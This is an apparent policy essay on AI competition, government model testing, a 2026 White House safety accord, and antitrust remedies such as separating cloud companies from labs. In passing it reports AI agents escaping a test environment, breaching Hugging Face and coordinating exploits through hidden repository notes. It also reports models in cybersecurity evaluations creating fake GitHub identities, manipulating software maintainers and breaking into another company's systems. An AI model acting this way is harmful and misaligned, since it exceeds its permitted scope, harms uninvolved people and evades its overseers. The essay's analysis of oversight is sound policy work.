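Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examined the growth of Fitch, which challenged the dominance of Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Fitch gained more market share in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare the older agencies' ratings across industries and over time. Where Fitch's share grew, the older agencies' ratings rose, tracked bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting defaults.

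That result is less certain than the one on vehicle inspections, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) tried to correct for this and found no evidence that competition inflated ratings. An agency's need to keep its reputation with investors can restrain it from inflating ratings, since a rating that investors don't trust is of little use to the borrower who paid for it. Drivers don't need to care about an inspection facility's reputation, because the state accepts a pass certificate from any facility.

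### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The industries differ in what buyers can see, how prices are set, who bears the harm and whether an outside body enforces a minimum standard.

| Setting | Can buyers see safety? | Price | Who bears the harm? | Outside check | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines after 1978 | Poorly | Free | Mostly passengers and crew | Strong | Accidents kept falling |
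| US nuclear plants after sale | Little reason to look | Market | Owners in a shutdown, the public in a disaster | Strong | No clear harm |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Poorly | Negotiated | Patients | Weak on quality | Slightly more heart-attack deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Somewhat | Fixed | Patients | Published ratings | Fewer heart-attack deaths, worse hip and knee surgery |
| Emissions inspections | They see leniency and want it | Capped | The public | Imperfect | More leniency |
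| Credit ratings | Borrowers see and want high ratings | Mostly paid by borrower | Investors | Weak at the time | Higher ratings, though disputed |

Buyers of AI can compare prices and benchmark scores much more easily than they can judge whether a model will deceive its overseers. Buyers in the English hospital market of the 1990s could similarly see prices better than quality. Published safety tests could help customers who want a reliable model. But customers who find safeguards annoying could use the same results to choose the most permissive model, much as drivers choose garages that are lenient in inspecting cars.

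No regulator sets the price of frontier models, and fixing it would probably not reproduce the gains in heart-attack care. Fixed prices can help in hospitals because better care attracts patients. Labs that could not compete on price would still compete on capability, which is much of what people worried about a race want to slow down.

A bigger difference is who bears the harm. Airline crashes kill an airline's own customers and crew, while the victims of an AI catastrophe might never have used the model. Nuclear power is the closest comparison, because a regulator can shut down a plant that endangers outsiders, which costs the owner money. A regulator with the power to suspend a model could put similar financial pressure on a lab. Competition might strengthen that pressure, since a suspended lab would lose customers to its rivals. But the regulator would have to act on warning signs before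 an irreversible accident, and suspension might come too late if the lab had already lost control of the model or published its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

Outside oversight is weaker for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. The FAA can ground aircraft and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close reactors, and both have decades of engineering standards to enforce. AI developers do most of their own testing, which resembles the delegated certification of the 737 MAX, and their tests are much less mature. Competition among airlines and nuclear plants did little visible harm under strong regulators, which is weak evidence about its effects where there is no strong regulator.

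AI may also offer fewer chances to learn from accidents. Rose's sample contained roughly a thousand airline accidents, yet the main estimate was only marginally significant. Nobody can wait for that many AI catastrophes. Near misses, such as the 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment, may be the best substitute. But researchers do not yet know which near misses predict a disaster, and labs have some control over which become public.

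The research on inspectors is evidence against letting labs choose and pay their own evaluators in an open market. An evaluator might have only a few clients. If it did equal business with five labs, it could lose a fifth of its revenue by offending one, a much larger share than a garage loses when one driver goes elsewhere. Labs have some reason to want honest results, since an undetected flaw can embarrass them or harm their own staff, but that reason is weakest for dangers that fall on outsiders. A government could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning evaluators to labs, paying the evaluators from a common fund and having a second team repeat some of the tests. Evaluators could then compete to find flaws that others had missed.

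## What model testing changes and what it leaves as it was

American labs still choose most of their outside evaluators and decide which models government officials see. If one of these labs finishes a new flagship model in December 2026, several groups may examine it before customers can use it, but the lab decides whether to release it.

### From training to release

The lab's own staff test the model first, usually under the company's published safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy. If tests show that a dangerous ability, such as hacking, has passed a threshold in the policy, the company is supposed to add protections, such as tighter security around the model's weights or filters on user requests. The company sets the threshold itself, and its executives judge whether the protections are good enough.

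Government testers may examine the model next. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that frontier developers already work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, on evaluations before release. The government can test with resources that no company has, including classified intelligence. A lab can check whether its model knows the chemistry of a nerve agent, but the lab may not know at which step real weapons programmes have failed.

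The lab can also submit its model for a federal security review under an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The period was 90 days in an earlier draft. Trump was due to sign that version in late May but postponed it after the industry objected, according to a consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

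Officials spent two months working out the details of the review and presented them to the big AI companies in early August, but did not publish them. Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the process. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the review covers closed models (those whose developers keep the weights to themselves) with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a risk to national security. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the benchmarks behind that decision may be classified. Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials can keep it for up to 30 days in a high-security environment.

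The lab does not have to take part in the review. If reviewers find something alarming and the lab disagrees, it can presumably release the model anyway, although officials can informally press a company that wants government contracts. A lab can also be stricter than anyone asks. In the spring, before there was any order to review models, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recounts.

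In September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the rules. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the process "must be public". Without the published rules, outsiders cannot tell how rigorous a model's review was.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. Microsoft and Amazon, the two largest cloud companies, did not sign.

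The two-page accord describes four layers of controls and audits, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | Task | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and keep them from hacking into outside systems | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
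| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Formed by 31 December |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the others and receive their reports | Aims to meet by 31 January |

These layers cover training as well as release, so they start earlier than the June review. A model can do damage before anyone launches it. OpenAI's researchers have traced the breach of Hugging Face to early May, according to an account Nolan summarises. Agents working on an evaluation of an unreleased model were struggling with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The repository eventually became a sort of message board where they shared partial exploits and divided up the work. A review of a nearly finished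 product would have come too late to catch this.

The accord sets no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, complains that each company is meanwhile free to define the scope of its own oversight. The December dates limit this freedom only slightly, because a company must hire an auditor by December 31 but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules for them, but her question is fair because inspectors become lenient when customers can take their business elsewhere.

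The accord also does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Two identical models

Two hypothetical models give the same answer to every question. One belongs to a dominant cloud company, and the other to an independent lab that rents its computers from that company under an exclusive contract. An evaluator finds that both models give real help with cyberattacks unless a filter is switched on, and both developers deal with this danger by switching on the filter.

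Testing the model does not improve the lab's position in the market. The cloud company can still charge the lab more when the contract comes up for renewal, give its own researchers the newest chips first, or bundle its own model with storage that its customers already buy. The evaluator would not learn any of this by running more questions, because none of it is a property of the model.

Suppose the cloud company buys the lab. If four developers had shared the market equally, the purchase would raise the HHI from 2,500 to 3,750 and remove one rival, but both models' test scores would stay the same.

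Model testing also leaves the reward for arriving first unchanged. In Gan's model of the AI race, delaying every lab equally does not change who is likely to win, so a review that delays them all by a month leaves each with just as much to gain from getting ahead.

Some newer proposals look at companies as well as models. The accord's auditors, for example, are supposed to examine a company's controls. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) goes further and argues that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. An examiner with access to a whole company could notice more, including a model that the company uses internally and never releases. But noticing that a lab depends on one supplier does not give the lab a second one. Nvidia signed the accord and supplies most of the world's AI processors, yet the four layers concern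 the safety of models, not which labs get Nvidia's chips or at what price.

### Would stricter audits slow the race?

Gan applies the model to the accord and finds that it would not slow the race, because each lab could still decide how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. To estimate this effect, Gan requires every lab in the model to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety and then lets the labs race as before.

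| Computing power spent on safety | Computing power that racing labs spend on capability | Chance of catastrophe when labs race | Chance under one common pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

With five times as much safety work, the risk falls by 21 percentage points but remains above one half. Labs offset part of the gain by speeding up, because a month of delay now reduces the risk slightly less when less risk remains, while a month's head start is worth as much as before.

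The speeding up is less important than it may seem, though. If the labs had kept capability research at 50 per cent, Gan's formulas put the risk at about 46 per cent. Labs therefore give back roughly 8 points out of a possible 29. Most of the remaining danger comes from how fast they were already going. Another reason is that safety work has diminishing returns in the model. Half of what labs learn about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it. Raising the share from 5 to 25 per cent thus multiplies the pace of learning by

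0.5 + 0.5 × √5 ≈ 1.6

These results assume Gan's baseline of three labs and a 75 per cent risk at full speed, and that each lab chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period. Because Gan's labs gain nothing from serving customers, those in the bottom row stop doing so and put 25 per cent of their computing power into safety and 75 per cent into capability research. No real lab could go without customers for the 16 months or so that this race lasts. A lab that needed its customers' money would probably speed up less, and the audits would then help somewhat more than the table shows.

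However, Gan chose the 25 per cent figure, and the accord does not commit anyone to spending a particular share on safety. A company could satisfy all four layers without spending more on safety than it does now.

The calculation also leaves out the main way a test could slow a lab, which is by stopping it. In Gan's model the labs never fail an audit, yet one of the model's inputs comes from a scenario in which they could. The AI Futures Project imagined a regime where outside assessors estimate the risk each company poses and the government caps it, and judged that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. That is a forecasters' guess about an imaginary regime, but it seems right that an audit backed by a cap would do more than one whose findings go to a board committee. Gan points out that turning the accord's four layers into law would make them compulsory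 but would still let each lab set its own speed.

The June review may contain a small brake of this sort. According to reports that Nolan cites, a company's own employees would have limited access to a model while the government has it. Labs use their best models to help build the next ones, so a month of limited access to the newest model could slow research a little. This would slow only the labs that take part.

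### Does testing favour large companies?

Testing isn't quite neutral between firms, though the argument so far has treated it that way. Tim Wu, a law professor who had advised the Biden White House on competition, argued in 2023 that AI rules with fixed compliance costs can favour large firms. Suppose that testing, audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year whatever the size of the company. That is 0.05 per cent of sales for a company with OpenAI's revenue of over $40 billion, but 20 per cent for a start-up with sales of $100 million.

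Testing costs are unlikely to keep new labs out of frontier development, because training a frontier model already requires an enormous amount of spending on computing power. If a new lab spends $2 billion on that, another $20 million for testing adds 1 per cent. The cost becomes a serious barrier when the rules also cover models well behind the frontier, built by companies with far less money. The June review reportedly applies only to state-of-the-art models, which should spare most small developers. But a person familiar with the August briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art". Small companies can't plan around a threshold they aren't allowed to see.

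Smaller labs seem more worried about reputation than about cost. Many of them publish their weights, and open-weight models appear to fall outside the review, which saves their developers up to a month of waiting. In Gan's calibration, a month's head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8 per cent, so the exemption could help smaller labs catch up. But some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has, in effect, approved. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". It is too early to say whether the head start or the loss of customers will matter more. Secrecy should limit the loss of customers, since buyers who cannot find out which models the government has reviewed, or what those models had to pass, have little basis for preferring them. A lab could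 still advertise that its model had been through the process.

Early access can also shift competition among customers. A power company that gets a strong model a month before the public can find and repair holes in its own software, which is the purpose of the scheme. If the "trusted partners" include software firms or banks, those companies also get a month's head start on rivals that are not on the list, which the government has not published.

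The accord's six signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set the standards, which raises antitrust questions of its own. They might settle on a form of monitoring that is cheap for a company with its own data centres and expensive for one that rents. If Congress later made that standard compulsory, a new lab would have to meet a rule that its competitors had written around their own operations. This could happen without bad faith, because engineers naturally propose what already works at their own companies.

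A strict enough test could change the number of competitors. If a regulator blocked a lab's flagship model, the lab would lose sales to its rivals and might have to merge with one of them. A ban on releasing the weights of powerful models would remove a source of cheap alternatives to the closed labs. American testing in late 2026 does neither. Its effect on the market is probably small, largely because the testing is weak. Whoever makes the tests binding will also have to consider competition.

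### What a break-up would not find

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity evaluations on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software projects. The institute counts these as a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. Its researchers still do not fully understand why the models turned from the test environment to real targets.

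No change in ownership would have revealed this. If a court had split Anthropic in two in June, both companies would have had the same model with the same tendencies. Anyone concerned mainly with a particular danger in a particular system therefore has a decisive reason to test for it, whatever else they do about the industry.

Testing is also much quicker than antitrust action. The institute could act on what it saw within weeks, and it is now building network controls and real-time monitoring to catch similar behaviour earlier. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and did not get a ruling on remedies until September 2025. If AI keeps developing at the pace of the last few years, models would be very different by the time a case that long against today's leading lab ended, and another lab might be in the lead.

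The same episode shows that testing carries its own risks, because the people affected by those 19 actions were not part of any experiment. Meta had a similar accident when a contractor, Irregular, misconfigured a test and left the Muse Spark 1.1 model connected to the internet. The model broke into another company's systems and made changes there. A bigger problem in the long run may be that models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* A good result shows that testers found no danger with the methods they had, so it becomes weaker evidence of safety as those methods become less suited to the newest models.

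Even imperfect tests can supply facts needed to apply market rules. Evaluators can measure how far two models' failures overlap, which would help a court judge whether a break-up had added any variety. In Gan's calculation, a limit on the speed of research does far more than audits, but it would require somebody to check how each lab uses its computing power. Auditors already inside the company are well placed to do this. Before separating a cloud company from its lab, a court would want to know which safeguards the cloud company's staff operate, such as the systems that detect a stolen copy of the weights, so that those safeguards do not stop working when the companies split.

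## Breaking up AI companies and separating clouds from labs

Most proposals to restructure the AI industry target cloud–lab partnerships, in which a cloud company gives an AI lab money or computing power in return for equity, revenue, exclusivity or access to models. A few would go further and separate a lab from its parent company or split a lab in two. Antitrust lawyers call such measures structural remedies because they change who owns what. Their effect on safety is hard to predict, partly because labs face pressure from investors, suppliers and rivals, and no remedy removes all of it.

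### How a cloud–lab partnership works

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab agrees to spend the same amount renting the cloud company's computers. If the computers cost $6 billion to provide, the cloud company has in effect bought $10 billion of shares for $6 billion, and it can also report $10 billion of new revenue. Cloud companies make some investments partly in computing credits, which the lab can spend only with the company that issued them. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) describes this loop and adds that cloud companies count rises in the value of their stakes as income. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

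The table gives the main terms of the three best-known partnerships. The Anthropic figures come from the company's final prospectus, as reported in Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). The OpenAI terms come from OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* and The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. The planned purchases come from 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026).

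| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in the lab | about 27% | 14.6%, without votes | 13.4%, without votes |
| Lab's spending on the cloud | a further $250 billion planned | at least $110 billion by April 2036 | at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Cloud company's cut of sales | 20% of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total | a fee on sales through its marketplace | a fee on sales through its marketplace |
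| Exclusivity | none since April 2026, but products normally reach Microsoft's cloud first | none, though Amazon is the main cloud | none |

Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in April 2026. In exchange, it stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Quartz, 2026), so the companies no longer have to decide whether OpenAI has built AGI before calculating what OpenAI owes. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026).

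Amazon and Google cannot vote their Anthropic shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects most of the board. The cloud companies' influence comes mainly from contracts. Sales through their marketplaces and Microsoft's produced about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warns in the filing that the companies running these marketplaces can see its prices and may meet their own computing needs before Anthropic's.

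The contracts also commit Anthropic to heavy spending. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Spread evenly, the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $34 billion a year. That is nearly $3 billion a month, or half of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic stopped training new models for a month over a safety concern, it would still owe this money, though it could use the idle chips to serve customers. It could afford a short pause, since it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, but a long slowdown would be harder. Anthropic tells investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1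 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

### What regulators have made of the partnerships

Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of these three partnerships in January 2025. They found that the cloud companies had gained equity, rights to revenue and some rights to be consulted, while the labs had to spend much of the investment with the investor. The staff warned that the deals could limit other labs' access to computing power and engineers, and make it costly for the partner lab to change clouds. They also worried that the cloud companies could see sensitive technical and business information. A letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes a concern in the report about "locking in the market dominance of large incumbent technology firms". The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but Sharma sees their report as a guide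 for future cases.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked at the same three partnerships and took no action. In 2024 it found that Anthropic's British business was too small for the authority to review Amazon's deal, and that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to review. The European Commission had already decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI on a lasting basis, which put the deal outside EU merger law.

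These decisions were based on jurisdiction, and none of them found that the partnerships were good for competition. Anthropic has grown enormously since 2024, so the size test that let Amazon's deal through would probably not let a similar one through today.

### Hiring the staff and leaving the company

A large company can also absorb a smaller one without buying it, by hiring its leaders and licensing its technology. The senators' letter lists six such deals.

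| Date | Companies | What the larger company got |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection | access to models for about $650 million, and most of the staff |
| June 2024 | Amazon and Adept | a licence and the co-founders |
| August 2024 | Google and Character.AI | a licence and the co-founders |
| June 2025 | Meta and Scale AI | 49% of the company for over $14 billion, and its chief executive |
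| July 2025 | Google and Windsurf | a licence, two founders and research staff, for $2.4 billion |
| December 2025 | Nvidia and Groq | a licence for $20 billion, and the founder and president |

Companies must notify the American antitrust agencies of large purchases of voting shares or assets, then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing the deal. Hiring people does not count as a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence generally does not either. Buying non-voting shares, such as those Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic, also needs no notice. However, under a federal rule, the agencies must disregard any arrangement made to avoid notification and look at the substance of the deal. They can also challenge a deal that nobody had to report.

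FTC chair Andrew Ferguson announced on 16 January 2026 that the agency would examine these hiring deals. In February, the senators urged the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse any that broke the law. The Justice Department was already investigating whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid review. The British authority and the European Commission both treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team as a kind of merger, but the British authority cleared it and the Commission dropped the matter because it lacked jurisdiction.

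The deals matter for safety partly because they change which companies are competing. Inflection stopped competing at the frontier, but Microsoft gained a model-building team, so the number of competitors hardly changed. The Scale AI deal affected a supplier that several labs shared. Google, Scale's largest customer, cut ties because it regarded Scale as effectively part of Meta. A lab that bought a large stake in a model evaluator could cause the same problem, since its rivals would no longer want to show that evaluator their unreleased models.

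### Who could order a structural remedy

| Remedy | Who could order it in the United States | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ban cloud companies from owning models | Congress | a new law |
| Make a cloud company sell its stake in a lab | a federal court, or the FTC subject to appeal | section 7 of the Clayton Act |
| Spin a lab out of its parent | a federal court, or the FTC subject to appeal | section 7 if buying the lab harmed competition, or section 2 of the Sherman Act if the parent unlawfully kept a monopoly |
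| Split a lab in two | a federal court | section 2 |
| Block a merger | a federal court, or the FTC subject to appeal | section 7 |

The Supreme Court has forced a supplier to sell its stake in a customer before. The chemical company du Pont bought about 23 per cent of General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and sold it paint and fabrics. In 1957 the Court held that the stake violated section 7 because it gave du Pont an advantage over other suppliers, and in 1961 it ordered du Pont to sell the shares. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is larger than du Pont's was in General Motors. Amazon's stake in Anthropic would reach 23.6 per cent if Amazon converted all its notes into shares, but its contract stops conversions once it holds more than 12 per cent. Amazon chose not to waive that limit when Anthropic went public. Sharma argues that Microsoft's stake fits the part of the 2023 merger guidelines on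 minority holdings, especially since internal emails suggest that Microsoft invested partly to keep OpenAI from moving to Amazon.

The government has had less success recently. In 2020 the FTC sued to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014. A judge ruled for Meta in November 2025 because the FTC had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly. An AI case could easily fail for the same reason, since the leading lab may change several times before trial.

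Unlike American agencies, Britain's competition authority can order a company to sell assets after a market investigation, even if nobody has broken the law. Its predecessor, the Competition Commission, did this in 2009 when it ordered the owner of Heathrow to sell other airports. But Britain would find it difficult to break up an American lab whose staff and computers are mostly in the United States.

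### Keeping cloud companies out of the model business

A ban on owning both clouds and models would be the broadest of these remedies. Ramzanali (2025) lists this structural separation first among six recommendations in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a Vanderbilt University blueprint for federal law. He argues that the owners of the big clouds have conflicting interests because they supply, buy from, compete with and invest in the same firms. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests several versions, such as keeping cloud companies out of the market for general-purpose models or making the largest technology companies sell their clouds. It would also consider stopping chip designers from investing in labs. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom bought Anthropic shares when it went public.

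Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, released the most sweeping plan on 1 October 2026. Her National AI Charter Act, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), is a legislative framework that she has not yet introduced as a bill. Every AI company would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years, and Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. The framework would also prohibit cross-shareholdings, shared executives and exclusive bundles, and would keep AI companies out of search and social media. On 1 December, Jayapal confirmed that Amazon's cloud division would have to sell either its infrastructure or its AI systems, according to Saxena's *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI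 Infrastructure and Systems* (2026).

Jayapal pairs this separation with compulsory testing. Developers of high-risk systems would have to show in isolated government facilities that the systems are safe, and get federal approval before release. Inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal argues that AI's risks are "driven by underlying market structures, surveillance business models, and profit motives". If so, tests alone would leave the causes in place. But a separated lab could still build a dangerous model, and only the tests and the approval requirement could stop that particular model. Congress might never learn whether the separation or the testing had worked, as with Glass–Steagall and deposit insurance.

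Separating cloud companies from labs would have slowed labs more in 2023 than it would now. Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Amazon and Google had supplied about $41 billion of that (29 per cent), if both figures count the same money. Anthropic then raised another $81.3 billion in its public offering. A ban on investment by cloud companies would make labs rely more on other investors, who have shown they are willing to invest. This would be harder for a young lab with few customers than for Anthropic, so the ban might protect the leading labs from new competitors.

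A cloud company without its own model might even speed up independent labs. Google now has a reason to keep its best chips for Gemini. If it had to give up Gemini, it would gain more by selling those chips to the highest bidder. Competition policy aims for this result, but it would give more computing power to labs that are racing.

The wording of a ban matters too. Jayapal's framework does not define "AI company", and "infrastructure" might include a lab's own data centres, in which case labs could never stop depending on the big clouds. But a cloud company that held no shares in a lab would be more willing to cut the lab off for behaving recklessly. Ramzanali would also make cloud companies check their customers' identities, which could help the government notice an undisclosed training run.

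Congress's power to approve charters could affect safety more than the separation itself. If Congress approved only a few large developers, it would limit the number of labs. It could also refuse charters to careless labs, although companies would lobby hard over each vote.

### Selling the stakes

A narrower remedy would make the cloud companies sell their shares in AI labs but let them keep building models. Sharma expects this to restore competition that shared ownership has weakened. If a customer worth $100 in profit leaves Gemini for Claude, Google gets back about $13 through its stake in Anthropic, plus whatever it earns from renting chips to Anthropic, so it has a little less reason to compete for that customer.

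People worried about a race may prefer that weakness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a stake in a rival reduces enmity, which is how much a team loses by coming second. If each of two teams owned 13.4 per cent of the other and cared only about profit, enmity would fall from 1 to about 0.87. If the teams had no information about capabilities, the chance of disaster would then fall from 50 to 42 per cent. Google's stake runs in only one direction, so the effect is probably smaller, but a forced sale would still make the race slightly more dangerous.

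Independence could also improve safety because a cloud partner that can sway a lab's board may weaken the board's ability to stop a dangerous project. OpenAI's board was meant to put the company's mission ahead of profit. Sharma notes that Microsoft's leaders weighed in on who should sit on it in November 2023, after it had briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Making a cloud partner sell its shares in a lab would only partly solve this, because a company that supplies most of a lab's computing power has influence even if it owns no shares.

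The stakes would also be hard to sell quickly. At the offering price, Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic were worth about $308 billion, nearly four times what the offering raised. A rushed sale could lower the share price and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Buyers without business ties to Anthropic would generally receive voting shares, but the founders' company would keep its 50.1 per cent of the vote.

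Anthropic would still owe the cloud companies minimum payments after they sold their shares in it. If the aim is to make it easier for labs to slow down, changing the payment contracts would probably help more than selling the shares. A regulator could, for example, let a lab postpone its payments during a pause that an outside evaluator had recommended. The lab would still face pressure from rivals. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI.

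### Spinning DeepMind out of Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in 2023. Since then, people worried about AI risk have argued over whether regulators should separate the lab from Google.

Supporters of breakups say that a DeepMind separated from Google would have less money, data and computing power, making larger models more expensive to build. They also think that large technology companies are less careful about AI risk than the labs they own, and push those labs to move faster. DeepMind's leaders once sought more independence from Google. Two independent labs might also find it easier to agree on precautions than Google and Microsoft would.

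Critics reply that Google would quickly build another lab. It would keep its chips, its data and probably many of its researchers, so the break-up would create a new competitor. A lawsuit that destroyed billions of dollars of value might also make companies afraid that discussing any kind of coordination would lead to another. And a lab that had been funded by Google's advertising profits would need its own income, which could push it to move faster. Monopoly profits can give researchers more time. For decades, profits from AT&T's telephone monopoly paid for basic research at Bell Labs, much of which had no immediate commercial use.

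The need for income is a serious objection because frontier research is expensive. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, about four times what it spent on serving customers. An independent DeepMind would need money on that scale. It might slow down because it could not raise enough, or it might release products sooner to impress investors. But Google already competes hard in AI, so DeepMind would face pressure to move quickly even if it stayed there.

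A court that separated DeepMind from Google could reduce the new company's need for quick revenue by giving it enough cash and computing power for several years. The spin-out would probably add a lab to the race unless the court also barred Google from building frontier models for a time. That bar would keep the number of labs the same, and the main question would then be whether DeepMind behaved better without its parent. Jayapal's framework would make the bar permanent if Google chose to keep its cloud.

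Unwinding the original purchase would be difficult in any case. Britain's merger law normally gives the authority only four months to act after a deal becomes public, and that deadline passed long ago. An American court could still hear a challenge, but a breakup would mean separating teams, software and products that have grown together for more than a decade.

### Splitting OpenAI

Senator Bernie Sanders told Axios in October 2025 that the government should break up OpenAI. His worries included lost jobs, AI companions and superintelligence. Axios does not report how he would divide the company. OpenAI replied that it was growing because people found its products useful, and that much larger companies had long shaped its field. The break-up would be unusually early, since OpenAI was ten years old at the time and AT&T was 99 when it had to split.

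To win a case under section 2, the government would first have to prove that OpenAI held a monopoly. American courts rarely find monopoly power when a company has less than half of a market, and usually look for considerably more. The government might be able to prove a monopoly in consumer chatbots, but that would be harder for frontier models in general, where Anthropic and Google are close rivals.

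If a court divided OpenAI into two competing labs, both could receive its best model, because the weights are files that are easy to copy. But the chips and experienced safety researchers would have to be divided between them. Both labs would then have to keep the same weights secure. If each had a 5 per cent chance of having them stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 10 per cent. The split would also add a rival while leaving total resources unchanged, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect firms to shift resources from safety to speed in that case.

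A court could instead separate ChatGPT from the lab that trains the models. The number of frontier labs would stay the same, and the lab would sell its models to ChatGPT and other applications, much like the provider in Tsoy's model, whose customers pay more for fewer accidents. That might improve everyday reliability, but it would do little about harms to people who never use the product.

### Blocking mergers

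Blocking a merger is much easier than undoing one, because the companies are still separate. The effect on safety depends on which companies are merging. If a regulator stops a cloud company from buying a lab, the number of labs stays the same and the lab keeps its own board. If it stops two frontier labs from merging, it preserves competition but also keeps an extra lab in the race. In Gan's baseline, that extra lab matters most when few labs are left.

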